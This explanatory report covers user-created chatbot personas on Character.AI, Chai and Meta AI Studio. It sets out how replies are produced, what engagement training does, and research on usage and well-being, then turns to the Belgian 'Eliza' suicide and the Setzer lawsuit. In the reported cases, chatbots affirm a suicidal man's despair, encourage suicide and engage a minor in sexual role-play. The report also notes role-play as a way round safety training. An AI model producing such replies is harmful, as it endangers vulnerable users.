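# User-created chatbot personas on consumer platforms and the harms they produced

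## How a user-created chatbot character works

A user-created chatbot character is a persona that a member of the public writes and a company's language model acts out. The creator supplies a name, a picture and some text, then publishes the character for strangers to chat with. Character.AI is the best-known platform for these characters. It had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024, most of them aged 24 or younger, according to press and web-traffic figures in Lee and Joseph (2026), *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*. Chai, Meta's AI Studio and OpenAI's GPT Store work the same way, though people mostly publish assistants rather than fictional characters on the GPT Store.

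Families have sued over deaths and injuries that they attribute to conversations with these characters. These disputes depend on who is responsible for a reply that no person wrote, in a conversation that the character's creator did not foresee. Several layers of text and software produce the reply, and different people control different layers.

An invented character, Ms Harrow, illustrates the layers. Her creator has written two lines, a description that reads "Strict teacher, hates excuses" and a greeting that reads "You're late. Homework on my desk, please." A user opens the chat and types that the bus broke down and the homework isn't finished.

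### From the base model to the creator's text

The bottom layer is the base model, the language model before anyone adds a character or platform instructions. It takes some text, computes which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next, adds one and repeats. Everything it can reproduce about teachers comes from its training data. Given only the user's message, the base model might continue the excuse, adding a flat tyre and a rude driver, because text that starts that way often continues that way.

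Fine-tuning turns this text-continuer into a conversation partner that stays in role. Chai's model of 2023 was a simple case: Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, describe GPT-J 6B, a small open model, with extra training on novels and other literature. Meta has published a far more detailed account. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trace 15 successive versions of the model behind AI Studio, starting from Meta's own Llama 3.1. Trained annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then picked the more engaging of two replies. Their choices trained a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score r. For a context x, its training minimises

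−log σ( r(x, chosen reply) − r(x, rejected reply) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen reply's score pulls ahead of the rejected one's. Meta then trained the chat model to produce replies that score well.

Meta's goal was engagement, which it measured on live users for seven days at a time. "Breadth" was the average share of periods in which a person used the characters, and "depth" was the amount of use among those who used them. The strongest versions raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 19.4%. Meta also trained a model to predict whether a user would write again within ten minutes, and used its predictions to help select sample replies for training. Meta decided against optimising such signals directly, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common.

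Character.AI, Chai and the companion app Nomi all told eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, that they had fine-tuned models on users' past chats. eSafety published the companies' answers in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* without testing them. According to the same answers, a single service can use many models. Of the models that Character.AI used between July and September 2025, about a third were its own, about half were commercial models that another firm had already fine-tuned, and the rest came from open communities. (These are shares of the number of models, not of the replies they generated.) Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) note in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that some platforms let the user choose the model. The same creator's text can therefore produce rather different characters, depending on the model.

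With fine-tuning for friendly chat and nothing else, the late pupil might read: "Oh no, buses are the worst! Shall we finish it together?"

The platform's instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, come next. Meta gives its model the system prompt, the character instructions and the conversation history, in that fixed order. Character.AI's prompts contained more. In a company engineering post that circulates in Chinese translation as *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, James Groeneveld lists the character, the type of chat, attributes of the user, pinned memories, the user's self-written persona, any experiments in progress and the entire history. The company assembled billions of these prompts a day. Suppose that Ms Harrow's platform asks for short replies and forbids characters to humiliate users. The offer of help gets shorter, but the rule about humiliation has no visible effect because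 nothing in this exchange would lead the character to break it.

The model replies as Ms Harrow only when it has the creator's text: "A bus is not an excuse. Sit down. You'll finish it at break." The creator's two lines change the reply from sympathetic to reproachful. They don't specify which subject she teaches, whether she ever relents, or what she does when a pupil cries. The model fills those gaps by drawing on all the teachers in its training data.

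### How little most creators write

Character.AI gave creators four main text fields:

| Field | Limit or requirement | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | A concise summary | A subtitle beside the name in listings |
| Greeting | Required in quick creation | The opening message, which sets the scene |
| Long description | 500 characters | The character's account of its traits, history and mannerisms |
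| Definition | 32,000 characters | Free-form text on how the character behaves |

Lee and Joseph describe the greeting requirement in the 2025 preprint of their study. An older Character.AI guide for creators, the *character book*, advertised the quick mode for making an interesting character in under a minute and left definitions to "adventurous" creators in an advanced mode.

Most people created characters the quick way. Lee and Joseph collected about three million character pages between July 2024 and January 2025, and found a long description on 33% of the characters and a definition on only 4%, so at least 63% had neither. The sample is not random, because the crawler started from creators on the front page, moved on to the accounts they followed, and took at most five characters from each. The 4% is also probably too low, because a crawler collects only what a page displays, and Wei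 and colleagues observe that most characters and platforms do not reveal the full definition. Even if the true figure were three times as high, only 12% of characters would have a definition.

Ms Harrow, with her two lines, is a fairly ordinary character. The model supplies most of the characterisation, and it has more material to draw on when the name is famous. Lee and Joseph link about a quarter of characters to an existing fandom, and for these the name alone can bring in whatever the model's training data contained about that figure.

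Other services arrange the fields differently. On Chai in 2023, creators picked keywords such as "bubbly" or "intelligent" and added a name and an image, according to Lu and colleagues. JanitorAI requires an opening message but not a scenario, according to its help page, *The Basics*. AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment* reports that Character.AI made room for longer material in 2026 with Lorebook, a test feature that lets creators attach locations, histories and backstories to a character.

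### The conversation and the filters

A language model stores nothing between replies, so the platform resends the accumulated text each time, with the newest message at the end. If the user blamed the bus on Monday and Tuesday and then blames it again, the text includes the earlier messages, and Ms Harrow can reply that this is the third time this week.

Models imitate the style of earlier turns in a conversation as well as using the facts in them. Nie and colleagues tried to reduce emoji use by removing every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the conversations in the training prompts contained emojis. A character's greeting sets the scene for the user and also gives the model a style to copy. Hobbyists learned this through practice, and the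 documentation for SillyTavern, a role-play program, advises a long first message because a short one makes later replies more likely to be short.

After a few hundred messages, the chat is much longer than a two-line character description. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so the early parts of a long conversation may fall outside it. JanitorAI treats the character's personality and scenario as "permanent" text that should stay in the window throughout, along with the chat memory and the user's own persona. It recommends keeping all of this under 2,500 tokens to leave room for the conversation.

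Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check text. Some run before a character goes public. In its 2023 system, Chai replayed thousands of logged conversations through each new character, ran a safety classifier (a program that sorts text into safe and unsafe) over the answers, and discarded characters that failed. Meta says its system automatically rejects a new character that fails any required check and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. Other filters run during the chat, checking the user's message before the model processes it and the reply before the user sees it.

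Platforms differed a good deal in how much they checked, according to the company answers that eSafety published for July to September 2025. Character.AI reported checking user messages on all its models, and replies on all those that produce text, images or video. Chai did not check user messages on 22% of its models. When a check did flag a message, a different model replied that the message was inappropriate. Chub AI, a smaller character platform, did not check replies at all. Ms Harrow's remark about the third bus would reach the user under any of these systems.

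### Whose instructions win

The company, the creator and the user can give a chatbot conflicting instructions. Platforms usually rank these instructions, with the company's first, the creator's second and the user's last. If the user asks Ms Harrow to be nice for once, the creator's instruction that she be strict should prevail. If the creator had written that she mocks pupils for their weight, the platform's ban on humiliation should prevail.

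AI laboratories publish rules along these lines, but the model receives all three parties' words as one continuous text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the ranking but does not guarantee it, even when the company's words come first. Nie and colleagues measured one part of this, obedience to the character's instructions, using another language model as judge. In mildly adversarial chats, the share of replies that broke those instructions fell from 26.6% in the second version to 5.8% in the eighth. On a broader set of tests, it was still about 16% in the fifteenth. Character.AI's *character book* likewise warned creators that a character built to play a word game may drop the game and follow along if the user changes the subject.

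Companies can insert their own rules into a user's character. Nomi told eSafety that, after tests exposed weaknesses, it added a hidden, permanent instruction to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. It put the instruction in each companion's "Boundaries" section, which users otherwise customise themselves. The instruction is present in every chat, but the model may not always follow it. An output filter has an advantage here because it can stop a reply whether or not the model followed its instructions.

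Acting a role can also conflict with safety training. Suppose Ms Harrow's user stops talking about homework and writes that he cannot cope any more. He may be speaking as the pupil in the story or as himself, and his words can be the same either way. Safety training pushes the model to drop the act, respond with concern and point him to help. But the role calls for another cold remark about excuses, and role-play fine-tuning has rewarded the model for staying in character in this way.

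Wei and colleagues measured far more unsafe answers on character platforms than from general-purpose models, and they suggest two likely causes. First, many platforms fine-tune their models for consistent personas and less restricted dialogue, and fine-tuning for one ability can damage a model's safety behaviour in areas that seem unrelated. Second, role-play is a well-known way to bypass a model's safety training, and models on these platforms role-play from the first message. Both explanations are plausible, but neither by itself separates the effect of the persona from that of the underlying model.

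Meta reduced "false refusals", in which the model declines a harmless request, from over 20% to under 5% on user traffic, and it also made replies less preachy. Both changes help a user who wants a strict teacher to stay strict, but the figures do not measure how often the model steps out of a role when it should, which makes the balance hard to judge from outside. Meta also included safety examples in the training and says that it released only versions that passed automated checks and adversarial testing. Dark dialogue is not always a failure, because fiction with only inoffensive characters would lack depth, as Wei and colleagues point out. They do not call for removing all unsafe conversation.

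### Character platforms and companion apps

The description so far covers platforms where one person writes a character and many others use it. Users of the companion app Replika instead build a relationship with a few personas, usually just one. A character platform may list hundreds of thousands of personas for anyone to try, and Wei and colleagues left Replika out of their comparison because of this difference. Nomi falls between the two, since its users can write a companion's backstory and preferences but cannot share the companion with anyone else.

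Sharing a badly written companion changes the risk it poses. While it is private, it reaches only its creator, who knows its instructions. On a character platform, it can reach thousands of people through search and recommendations, and most of them will see only the greeting and a line of description. The company also has to supervise a catalogue far too large for anyone to read.

The platforms at the centre of the cases all let users share the characters they create. Chai's 2023 paper counts from a launch date of 5 May 2022, but the timeline on Chai Research's website puts the App Store launch in November 2022.

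| Platform | Launch | Who writes the characters | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Public beta, 2022 | Users | No open-ended chat for under-18s since November 2025 |
| Chai | May 2022; App Store, November 2022 | Users | App users, with no robust age check in mid-2025; paying subscribers only in Australia since March 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT Store | January 2024 | ChatGPT users, who build custom GPTs | ChatGPT users |
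| Meta AI Studio | 29 July 2024 | Users | At launch, users of Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and the web version |

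## What people build on Character.AI and how they use it

Character.AI has about 18 million characters, according to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026). Most character pages are public, but the conversations are private. Researchers have therefore relied on the pages, forums where users discuss the site, surveys, and chat logs that a few hundred adults volunteered.

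### Fan fiction and romance

Lee and Joseph analysed 2.1 million English greetings from their crawl of Character.AI. They first estimated what share of characters belong to a fandom, meaning the following of a particular game, series, film or celebrity. They extracted the names in each greeting, grouped names that occurred together more often than expected by chance, and used language models to help match the groups to fandoms. On a strict count, which required a multi-word name such as "Levi Ackerman" or two names from the same fandom, 25.5% of characters qualified. Accepting any single matching name raised the share to 53.8%, but this count could include unrelated characters who share a name such as "Levi".

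The strict count misses many fandom characters, however. Human readers recognised a fandom in half of a small sample of greetings where the program had found none. Kieserman and colleagues used a language model to label 1,000 random characters and put the fandom share at 57%. The true share is probably closer to a half than a quarter.

Lee and Joseph then masked the names and sorted the greetings by theme. Romantic drama was among the most popular, with jealous boyfriends, shy crushes at school, and arranged marriages to princes and mafia bosses. Other groups offered a therapist or let the user play someone coming out as transgender. In one group, which Lee and Joseph call possibly alarming, another character discovers that the user self-harms and offers comfort.

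The greetings often cast the user as the less powerful character. Two readers who did not know the purpose of the exercise each judged 300 random greetings. They rated the user as less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%. They rated the user as more feminine in 33.3% and less feminine in 9.7%. Lee and Joseph worry that this reinforces gender roles, though they add that romance novels have long used the same plots.

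Based on the text that creators wrote, Lee and Joseph judge that the large majority of the site appears to be "relatively benign fanfiction". They say they cannot address the dangers to minors because they studied how people create characters, not how they use them. Their crawl also missed private characters and probably over-represented popular and active creators.

Character counts are also a poor measure of which characters people talk to. In the crawl, 1.6% of characters accounted for over 80% of all interactions. The median character had 373 interactions, while "Alice the Bully" had 259 million and "Psychologist" had 197 million. A theme found in 1% of characters could therefore account for almost none of the site's interactions or most of them.

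### Power, jealousy and violence in popular characters

Kieserman and colleagues compared popular characters with random ones. They collected the text of 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025, then coded the 1,468 most popular in English and 1,000 chosen at random. The median popular character had 28.8 million interactions, compared with 796 for the median random one.

| What the character's text contains | Popular (1,468) | Random (1,000) |
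|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A power imbalance | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment, such as obsession or extreme jealousy | 18% | 9% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| A school setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| A character from an existing fandom | 39% | 57% |

The popular characters were more intense than the random ones on every measure of the relationship. User taste is the obvious explanation, but two other factors may contribute. Popular characters came with more detail (88% stated a gender, against 76% of the random ones), which gave the coders more to find. People also find characters through the company's search and recommendations, so popularity reflects promotion as well as demand.

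The codes are broad. "Intimate" covers anyone from a wife to a secret crush. "Violence" covers both a man who hits the user and a character whose only violent trait is his job in the mafia. Kieserman and colleagues found that the language was not overly graphic and that characters were violent towards the user more often than the reverse. In some stories, the user's task is to make an abusive man fall in love with them.

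Only 23% of the popular characters had a stated age. About a fifth of those, or roughly 5% of the popular sample, included someone aged 13 to 17. Kieserman and colleagues also found texts that paired a minor with an adult, but they don't report how many.

A character's text shows what its creator wanted, but conversations can depart from it. The team also read 2,078 Reddit posts about the site. Some users complained that characters turned romantic or sexual without prompting, even in stories about families. Complaints that filters interrupted scenes users wanted were far more common. When a character behaved badly, some posters blamed the company, while others blamed the creator or the person chatting. A few creators put disclaimers in their characters' greetings saying that they did not fully control the replies.

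### What teenagers do with characters

Roughly three-quarters of American teenagers have used an AI companion, and more than half use one at least a few times a month, according to a nationally representative 2025 survey by Robb and Mann, cited in *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Kieserman and colleagues give 72% for April and May 2025. Both figures cover AI companions in general, not Character.AI specifically, and predate the company's ban on open-ended chat for under-18s. Character.AI has said that over half of its users belong to Generation Z or Generation Alpha, but Generation Z includes people well into their twenties.

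The closest look at young users is *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), which analysed 4,172 posts in which members introduced themselves on Character.AI's official server on Discord, a group-chat service. A third gave no age. Half said they were 13 to 17, about three-quarters of those who gave an age, and 22 people said they were under 13, below the site's minimum age. The members are enthusiasts and nobody checked their ages, so the proportion cannot be applied to all users.

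Of the members under 18, 59% said they had created at least one character, so these teenagers are often both creators and users. About 15% of the 13-to-17-year-olds mentioned a mental-health concern in their introduction without being asked.

To learn what the teenagers wanted from characters, Blake and colleagues examined 148 posts by under-18s and described three purposes:

- **Restoration** is comfort or release. Teenagers described "comfort bots" for a break-up or exam nerves, and sad stories that they used to make themselves cry.
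- **Exploration** is invention and experiment, including role-play with a large cast, fan fiction, and insulting a character to see how it replies.
- **Transformation** is working out who one is, for example by writing a character as a copy of oneself.

One teenager could move between all three. Members also changed their favourite characters as they took up new shows and games. This doesn't fit the picture of a lonely user attached to a single companion. The characters ranged from soothers and narrators to "proxies" for people the user knew, such as an annoying sister or a group of false friends.

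Teenagers wrote many of the dark characters themselves. Some complained that their villains kept developing morals, and others wanted fantasy violence that the filters blocked. Blake and colleagues argue that this play resembles what young people have long done in games like *The Sims*, though they don't claim that all of it is harmless. So a toxic character in a teenager's chat history is, on its own, weak evidence that someone else imposed it on them.

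Several young users described unwanted sexual or romantic advances by adult or family characters towards the underage characters they were playing. Others said that characters became romantic even though their definitions ruled it out. Blake and colleagues attribute this to the language model's bias towards romance, its poor adherence to the creator's text, and gaps in moderation. They did not test these causes, but if the reports are accurate, the creator's text cannot fully explain the behaviour. The 148 posts are evidence that the problem occurred, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because some came from channels for complaints and feature requests.

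### Companionship and well-being

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. Participants answered six questions about their well-being, covering life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. Of them, 237 also donated chat logs containing 464,687 messages.

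Only 11.8% of respondents chose companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a character. Of those who donated chat logs, 92.9% had at least one conversation that the researchers classed as companionship.

The people who named companionship as their main reason reported lower well-being than the others, by 0.48 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and intensity of use. The paper calls this a standardised coefficient, but the intercept of about 4.6 suggests that well-being stayed on its original scale. If so, the gap is about half a point in a person's average answer. The gap was 0.32 when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions and 0.27 when they identified it from chat logs.

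Intensity of use complicates this. The researchers measured it with questions about time, number of characters, emotional connection and daily routine. Leaving out the control variables, their fitted model was

well-being = constant + 0.30 × intensity − 0.40 × companionship − 0.31 × intensity × companionship

where companionship is 1 for people who named it as their main reason and 0 for everyone else. Intensity is in standard deviations from the average. For people with other reasons, each step up in intensity goes with 0.30 more well-being. For companionship users, the two intensity terms nearly cancel (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01), so heavier use goes with almost no difference. The gap between the groups is therefore 0.09 among fairly light users and 0.71 among fairly heavy ones. This widening did not reach statistical significance with either of the other two measures of companionship, so it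 is less secure than the gap itself.

These findings don't show that companionship with a character makes people unhappy, because everyone answered only once and unhappy people may seek out companionship in the first place. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason. The gap was only 0.22 in a separate model that included the size of people's social networks but left out intensity.

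Zhang and colleagues then surveyed 1,182 adults and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Use at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. It had a small indirect association, of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users and those who did reported lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link. But the second survey measured use, time with people and well-being together, so unhappiness or isolation could have come before the heavy use.

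Nearly 63% of participants dropped out of the study, and the heaviest users of the site were more likely to do so. The researchers applied a statistical correction for this, but it can't show what happened to those who left.

### How common serious harm is

The surveys excluded minors, although many of the lawsuits are about harm to them. The study of young users included minors but did not measure what happened to them. Neither design can show the rate of suicide, self-harm or sexual exploitation among Character.AI's users.

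Even a perfect survey of this size could miss rare events. If researchers questioned 1,131 users at random and found no case of some serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 1,131, or 1 in 377, at 95% confidence. On a site with 20 million monthly users, that would be about 53,000 people. A small average effect on well-being is therefore compatible with either severe harm to a few users or no severe harm at all.

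The donated logs show that some users discuss serious distress with characters. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 18% of the conversations that Zhang and colleagues classed as highly personal, not 18% of all conversations or users. Donors chose which chats to share, and a language model sorted them, which is difficult when users may be role-playing. The figure also doesn't show whether the replies helped or hurt. Benchmarks of unsafe replies, such as the one by Wei and colleagues, measure how models answer prepared questions, not how often users receive unsafe replies.

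Reported deaths and lawsuits are not enough to calculate the rate either. Some families never see the chat logs, so cases go uncounted. Among 20 million people, some will be suicidal for reasons unrelated to the site, so a death after heavy use does not by itself show that the site caused it.

The studies show that dark themes are common in ordinary use. Of the most popular characters, 22% involve violence and 26% a power imbalance, so researchers cannot identify the few conversations that end in serious harm from these features alone. To estimate how many conversations end that way, they would need a random sample of full conversations, with users' ages and some record of what happened to them afterwards. Character.AI has the conversations, but outside researchers have had to rely on what users chose to share.

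## Chai and the death of a user in Belgium

In early 2023, a Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a character called Eliza on the Chai app. His widow later found the chats on his computer and phone and let the newspaper La Libre read them. The fullest account is La Libre's interview with her, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), published on 28 March. The newspaper called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their two young children.

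Pierre was a health researcher who had become obsessed with climate change about two years earlier. He set aside his doctoral thesis, withdrew from his family and turned to religion. He came to see artificial intelligence as the only way out of the climate crisis. About a year before his death, and long before he found the app, Claire urged him to go to an emergency department when he was going through a difficult period. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment.

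His conversations with Eliza began with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. La Libre found that Eliza almost never contradicted him. Eliza later told him that his wife and children were dead, that he loved Eliza more than Claire, and that they would live together in paradise. According to Claire, he offered to sacrifice himself if Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence. In their last exchange, Eliza asked why he had not acted sooner if he wanted to die. The chatbot did not try to dissuade him, according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*.

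Claire is convinced that her husband would be alive without these conversations, and a psychiatrist he saw occasionally agrees. Their opinion deserves weight because they knew him, but it is not a court finding. Pierre's distress began before he used the app, and the newspaper printed only short excerpts from six weeks of chat. The excerpts better support the narrower claim that Eliza went along with a suicidal man's beliefs when it should have directed him to help.

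### What reporters found and what Chai changed

De Standaard was one of two news organisations that tested the app. Its article *Chatbot encourages Belgian to commit suicide* (2023) describes how its reporters created a new character, "Shirley", and posed as a depressed user. Shirley tried to cheer them up a few times, then encouraged suicide. No warning or helpline appeared during this or any earlier conversation about suicide. The app filtered sexually explicit content, but users could switch the filter off. It allowed 70 free messages a day and repeatedly promoted a subscription at €14 a month.

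De Standaard sent a screenshot to Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai Research, which made the app. He replied that the characters were meant to be friends, that nobody had intended harm, and that a very small team was working hard on safety. A few days later, he sent a screenshot of a new message urging users who mentioned suicide to contact a support organisation. He said the app had shown it since Monday, the day before Claire's interview appeared.

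William Beauchamp, Chai's chief executive, told Vice for *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) that the team had "worked around the clock" on the feature once it heard of the death. In the company's example, a character called Emiko answered a question about suicide with a disapproving remark and a helpline. The app still produced information about suicide methods when Vice tested it. The article describes this test inconsistently, first as needing "very little prompting" and later as an explicit request for help with suicide.

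### Who made Eliza

None of these accounts establishes which Eliza Pierre talked to or who wrote it. The most likely candidate is the app's default character, which Vice reported was called Eliza, but a search for the name also brought up several user-created Elizas with different personalities.

Pierre told his wife that Eliza was a chatbot created by an American start-up. That fits the default character, but he could have described any character on an American company's app the same way. However, Chai Research's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which gives user numbers from February 2024, states that users create all the bots on the platform. Taken literally, this would include the default Eliza, but it is a general answer for customers and may not describe how the default character was created in 2023.

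A third account came from Mieke De Ketelaere, an AI engineer who teaches at Vlerick Business School and had put the family in touch with the press. *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023) reports that she suspected people in Chai's community of bot makers had shaped Eliza for their own amusement. She pointed to oddly human replies such as "Work sucks". She first thought someone might be typing the answers live, then learned that the rules forbade this but let creators insert extracts of human dialogue.

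De Ketelaere's suspicion that a prankster was behind Eliza's colloquial remarks is possible but weakly supported. Chai's model had extra training on novels, so it could easily produce such remarks itself. She also treated Eliza's claim to remember earlier conversations as a lie, but a character can refer to any earlier messages that the platform resends to the model.

The case is therefore not a clear example of harm from a user-created persona. If Pierre used the default Eliza, Chai had chosen to show that character to its users. If he used another Eliza, a user had written its text, but Chai still supplied the model and the app. The single test with Shirley suggests the problem was not confined to one character, although the newspaper did not publish the personality it had given her.

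Chai had started from GPT-J, a model developed by the research group EleutherAI. Rialan told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" came from Chai's efforts.

### How Chai trained for engagement

Chai described some of that work in the same month as the news reports, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted users to chat for longer and return more often, and assumed that users who found the replies captivating would do both. They had already tried fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, which made the replies bland, and they preferred to fine-tune on literature.

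The next step was a reward model. Meta later trained its own on annotators' choices, but Chai took its labels from what users did. For each reply, the reward model estimated

R = P(y = 1 | the reply and the recent conversation)

where y is 1 if the reply counted as engaging and 0 if it did not. One rule set y to 0 for the last few replies before the user stopped writing and to 1 for all earlier ones. Suppose a conversation contains ten replies and the cut-off is two. The first eight count as engaging and the last two do not, whatever any of them contained. Another rule set y to 0 if the user pressed the button for a different reply. The team also tried labels from the star ratings that the app requested on 5% of replies. The full dataset held 50 million partial conversations.

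Chai then used the scores to choose replies, without changing the chat model itself. For each user message, the chat model generated four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app displayed the highest-scoring one. Conversations were about 14% longer with 16 candidates than with four, but generating more candidates required more computing and could slow the app down. A one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%, so the team kept to four.

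To measure the effect, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new users to groups and followed them for 30 days. One group's chatbots had no reward model, while the other groups' chatbots had reward models that predicted different events.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
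| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The best result was a relative gain of 30.3% in retention, plus or minus 4.5 percentage points. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, about 130 would have been active with the reward model. The preprint still has the placeholder "X%" for some other results, but these retention figures are complete.

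The reward model that produced the longest conversations raised retention the least. Avoiding replies that users rejected raised it more, which suggests that the method captured some real satisfaction as well as time spent. When people use the app for entertaining stories, coming back is a reasonable sign that they enjoyed them.

Continued use is a poor measure of success for someone in Pierre's state. Claire compared Eliza to a drug he could no longer do without, and a system that learns from continued use would have treated his constant return as success. The labels did not penalise harmful replies. If one candidate reply expressed concern and another agreed with his despair, the reward model would give the higher score to whichever made him more likely to keep writing. It also worked from a short stretch of text, at most 256 tokens (around 200 words) in the preferred version, so it could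 not account for a decline over six weeks.

Irvine and colleagues did not measure harmful replies, and neither they nor the press identify which version of the system Pierre used, so the paper can't show that engagement training caused Eliza's behaviour. Users in the retention test could talk to whichever characters they liked, and the gain appeared across all of them. This shows that Chai could change how people used the app without changing the characters.

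A separate test compared Chai's chat model with Pygmalion, a differently fine-tuned version of GPT-J. Switching to Pygmalion lengthened conversations by about 17%, while adding the reward model lengthened them by about 37%. Making both changes lengthened them by 54%, almost exactly the sum of the two effects.

### The safety framework of June 2023

Chai published its safety framework three months after the death became public. In it, Lu and colleagues set out three pillars: "content safeguarding", "stability and robustness", and "operational transparency and traceability". They mention neither the Belgian case nor the message that directed users to sources of help.

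Content safeguarding includes screening new characters with logged conversations, filtering uploaded images, and training the underlying model to give safe replies. The screening could catch a character written to be cruel, but it is less suited to one that passes and then goes along with a user's fears for six weeks. If the fault lies in the model that all the characters share, removing individual characters does not fix it. Safer training addresses that fault more directly, but Lu and colleagues report no test of how the model answers suicidal users.

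To keep its model stable and robust, Chai retrained it on recent conversations and updated the reward function using people's ratings and suggested replies. This helps the system keep up with what users want. As far as the excerpts show, Pierre wanted the chatbot to agree with him, and it did. A user like him might rate the most dangerous replies highly, and the update would then make such replies more likely.

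Under the third pillar, Chai kept logs of all conversations, reviewed some of them periodically and could trace any reply that a user flagged. But Pierre had little reason to report a character he trusted, and his family found his chats only after he died. Chai handled about two million conversations a day, so reviewing even 1% would have meant reading 20,000 a day at a company that De Standaard described as having only a handful of employees. Logs help to explain a failure afterwards, but to prevent a death Chai would also have needed a way to recognise a user in danger during the conversation and a plan for responding.

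The only safety measurement in the framework is a daily count of words:

s = words on Chai's list of unsafe terms ÷ all words in that day's conversations

The list covered hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A lower score meant a safer platform. Lu and colleagues credit updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023 with significant improvements, and they conclude that the model is safe to deploy.

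This score suits the Belgian case poorly. Eliza's promise of a shared life in paradise contains no obviously unsafe word, but a user's plea for help, or a reply that names suicide and offers a helpline, could make the score worse. The October 2022 improvement also came before Pierre's conversations, which probably took place in early 2023, so the platform could become safer by Chai's measure and still produce the replies he received.

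### Chai's practice in 2025 and 2026

The message that Chai added in March 2023 responded to the death more directly than anything in the framework. Yet Chai told eSafety that between July and September 2025 it did not direct users to support when it detected self-harm in their messages. Instead, it replied that their message was inappropriate, which is a rebuff to someone considering suicide. It is unclear from the published answers whether Chai had withdrawn the earlier message, limited it to certain countries or let it stop working.

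User reports were also rare. Chai confirmed 28 reports worldwide about self-harm material in those three months, compared with 642 at Character.AI. In early 2024, Chai claimed in its FAQ that it handled over 100 million conversations a month. If the volume was roughly similar in 2025, user reports could reveal only a tiny part of what happened in chats.

Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, dates the regulator's interim findings on Chai to 23 March 2026. By then, Chai had told eSafety of changes it had made or planned, including restrictions on free access, a better reporting system and real-time redirection of messages linked to certain harms. Of these, redirection comes closest to what Pierre's conversations lacked, but its value depends on whether it reliably leads a suicidal user to help.

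Other features still encourage people to return or let them steer a character towards the answers they want. According to *Chai AI*, a guide to the app by the regulator eSafety, characters may message users who are offline and ask them to come back. During a chat, users can change a character's personality, rewrite its messages or request new ones. These tools help users tell stories, but they also let a user in despair remove a reply that disagrees with him.

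## The families' lawsuits against Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two organisations that represented her, says on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, that this was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. Families in Texas, Colorado and New York later sued too. The defendants settled five cases in January 2026 before any reached a jury, so the families' accounts remain allegations. The main court ruling, in May 2025, was on whether Garcia's case could go ahead.

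### Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys character

Garcia (2024) states in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* that her son, Sewell, first used Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. App stores then rated the app suitable for ages 12 and over. By early summer, Sewell was spending more time alone in his bedroom and had left the school basketball team. His school cited him six times for lateness. He paid the $9.99 monthly subscription with money meant for snacks. In November and December, he saw a therapist five times. The therapist, who did not know that he used Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and advised him to spend less time on social media.

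Most of his conversations were with characters named after Daenerys, Rhaenyra, Aegon and Viserys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He also talked to a teacher character called Mrs Barnes and to at least two characters that offered emotional support or therapy. The most important was Daenerys, or "Dany". He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her and that they both became depressed when they were apart.

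Garcia alleges that several characters engaged in sexual role-play with her son, although he had mentioned his age in his chats. When he told Dany he was thinking about suicide, the character kept returning to the subject. At one point it asked whether he had a plan, and when he expressed doubts, it replied that his doubts were no reason not to go through with it. According to Garcia, the company neither offered him help nor alerted his parents.

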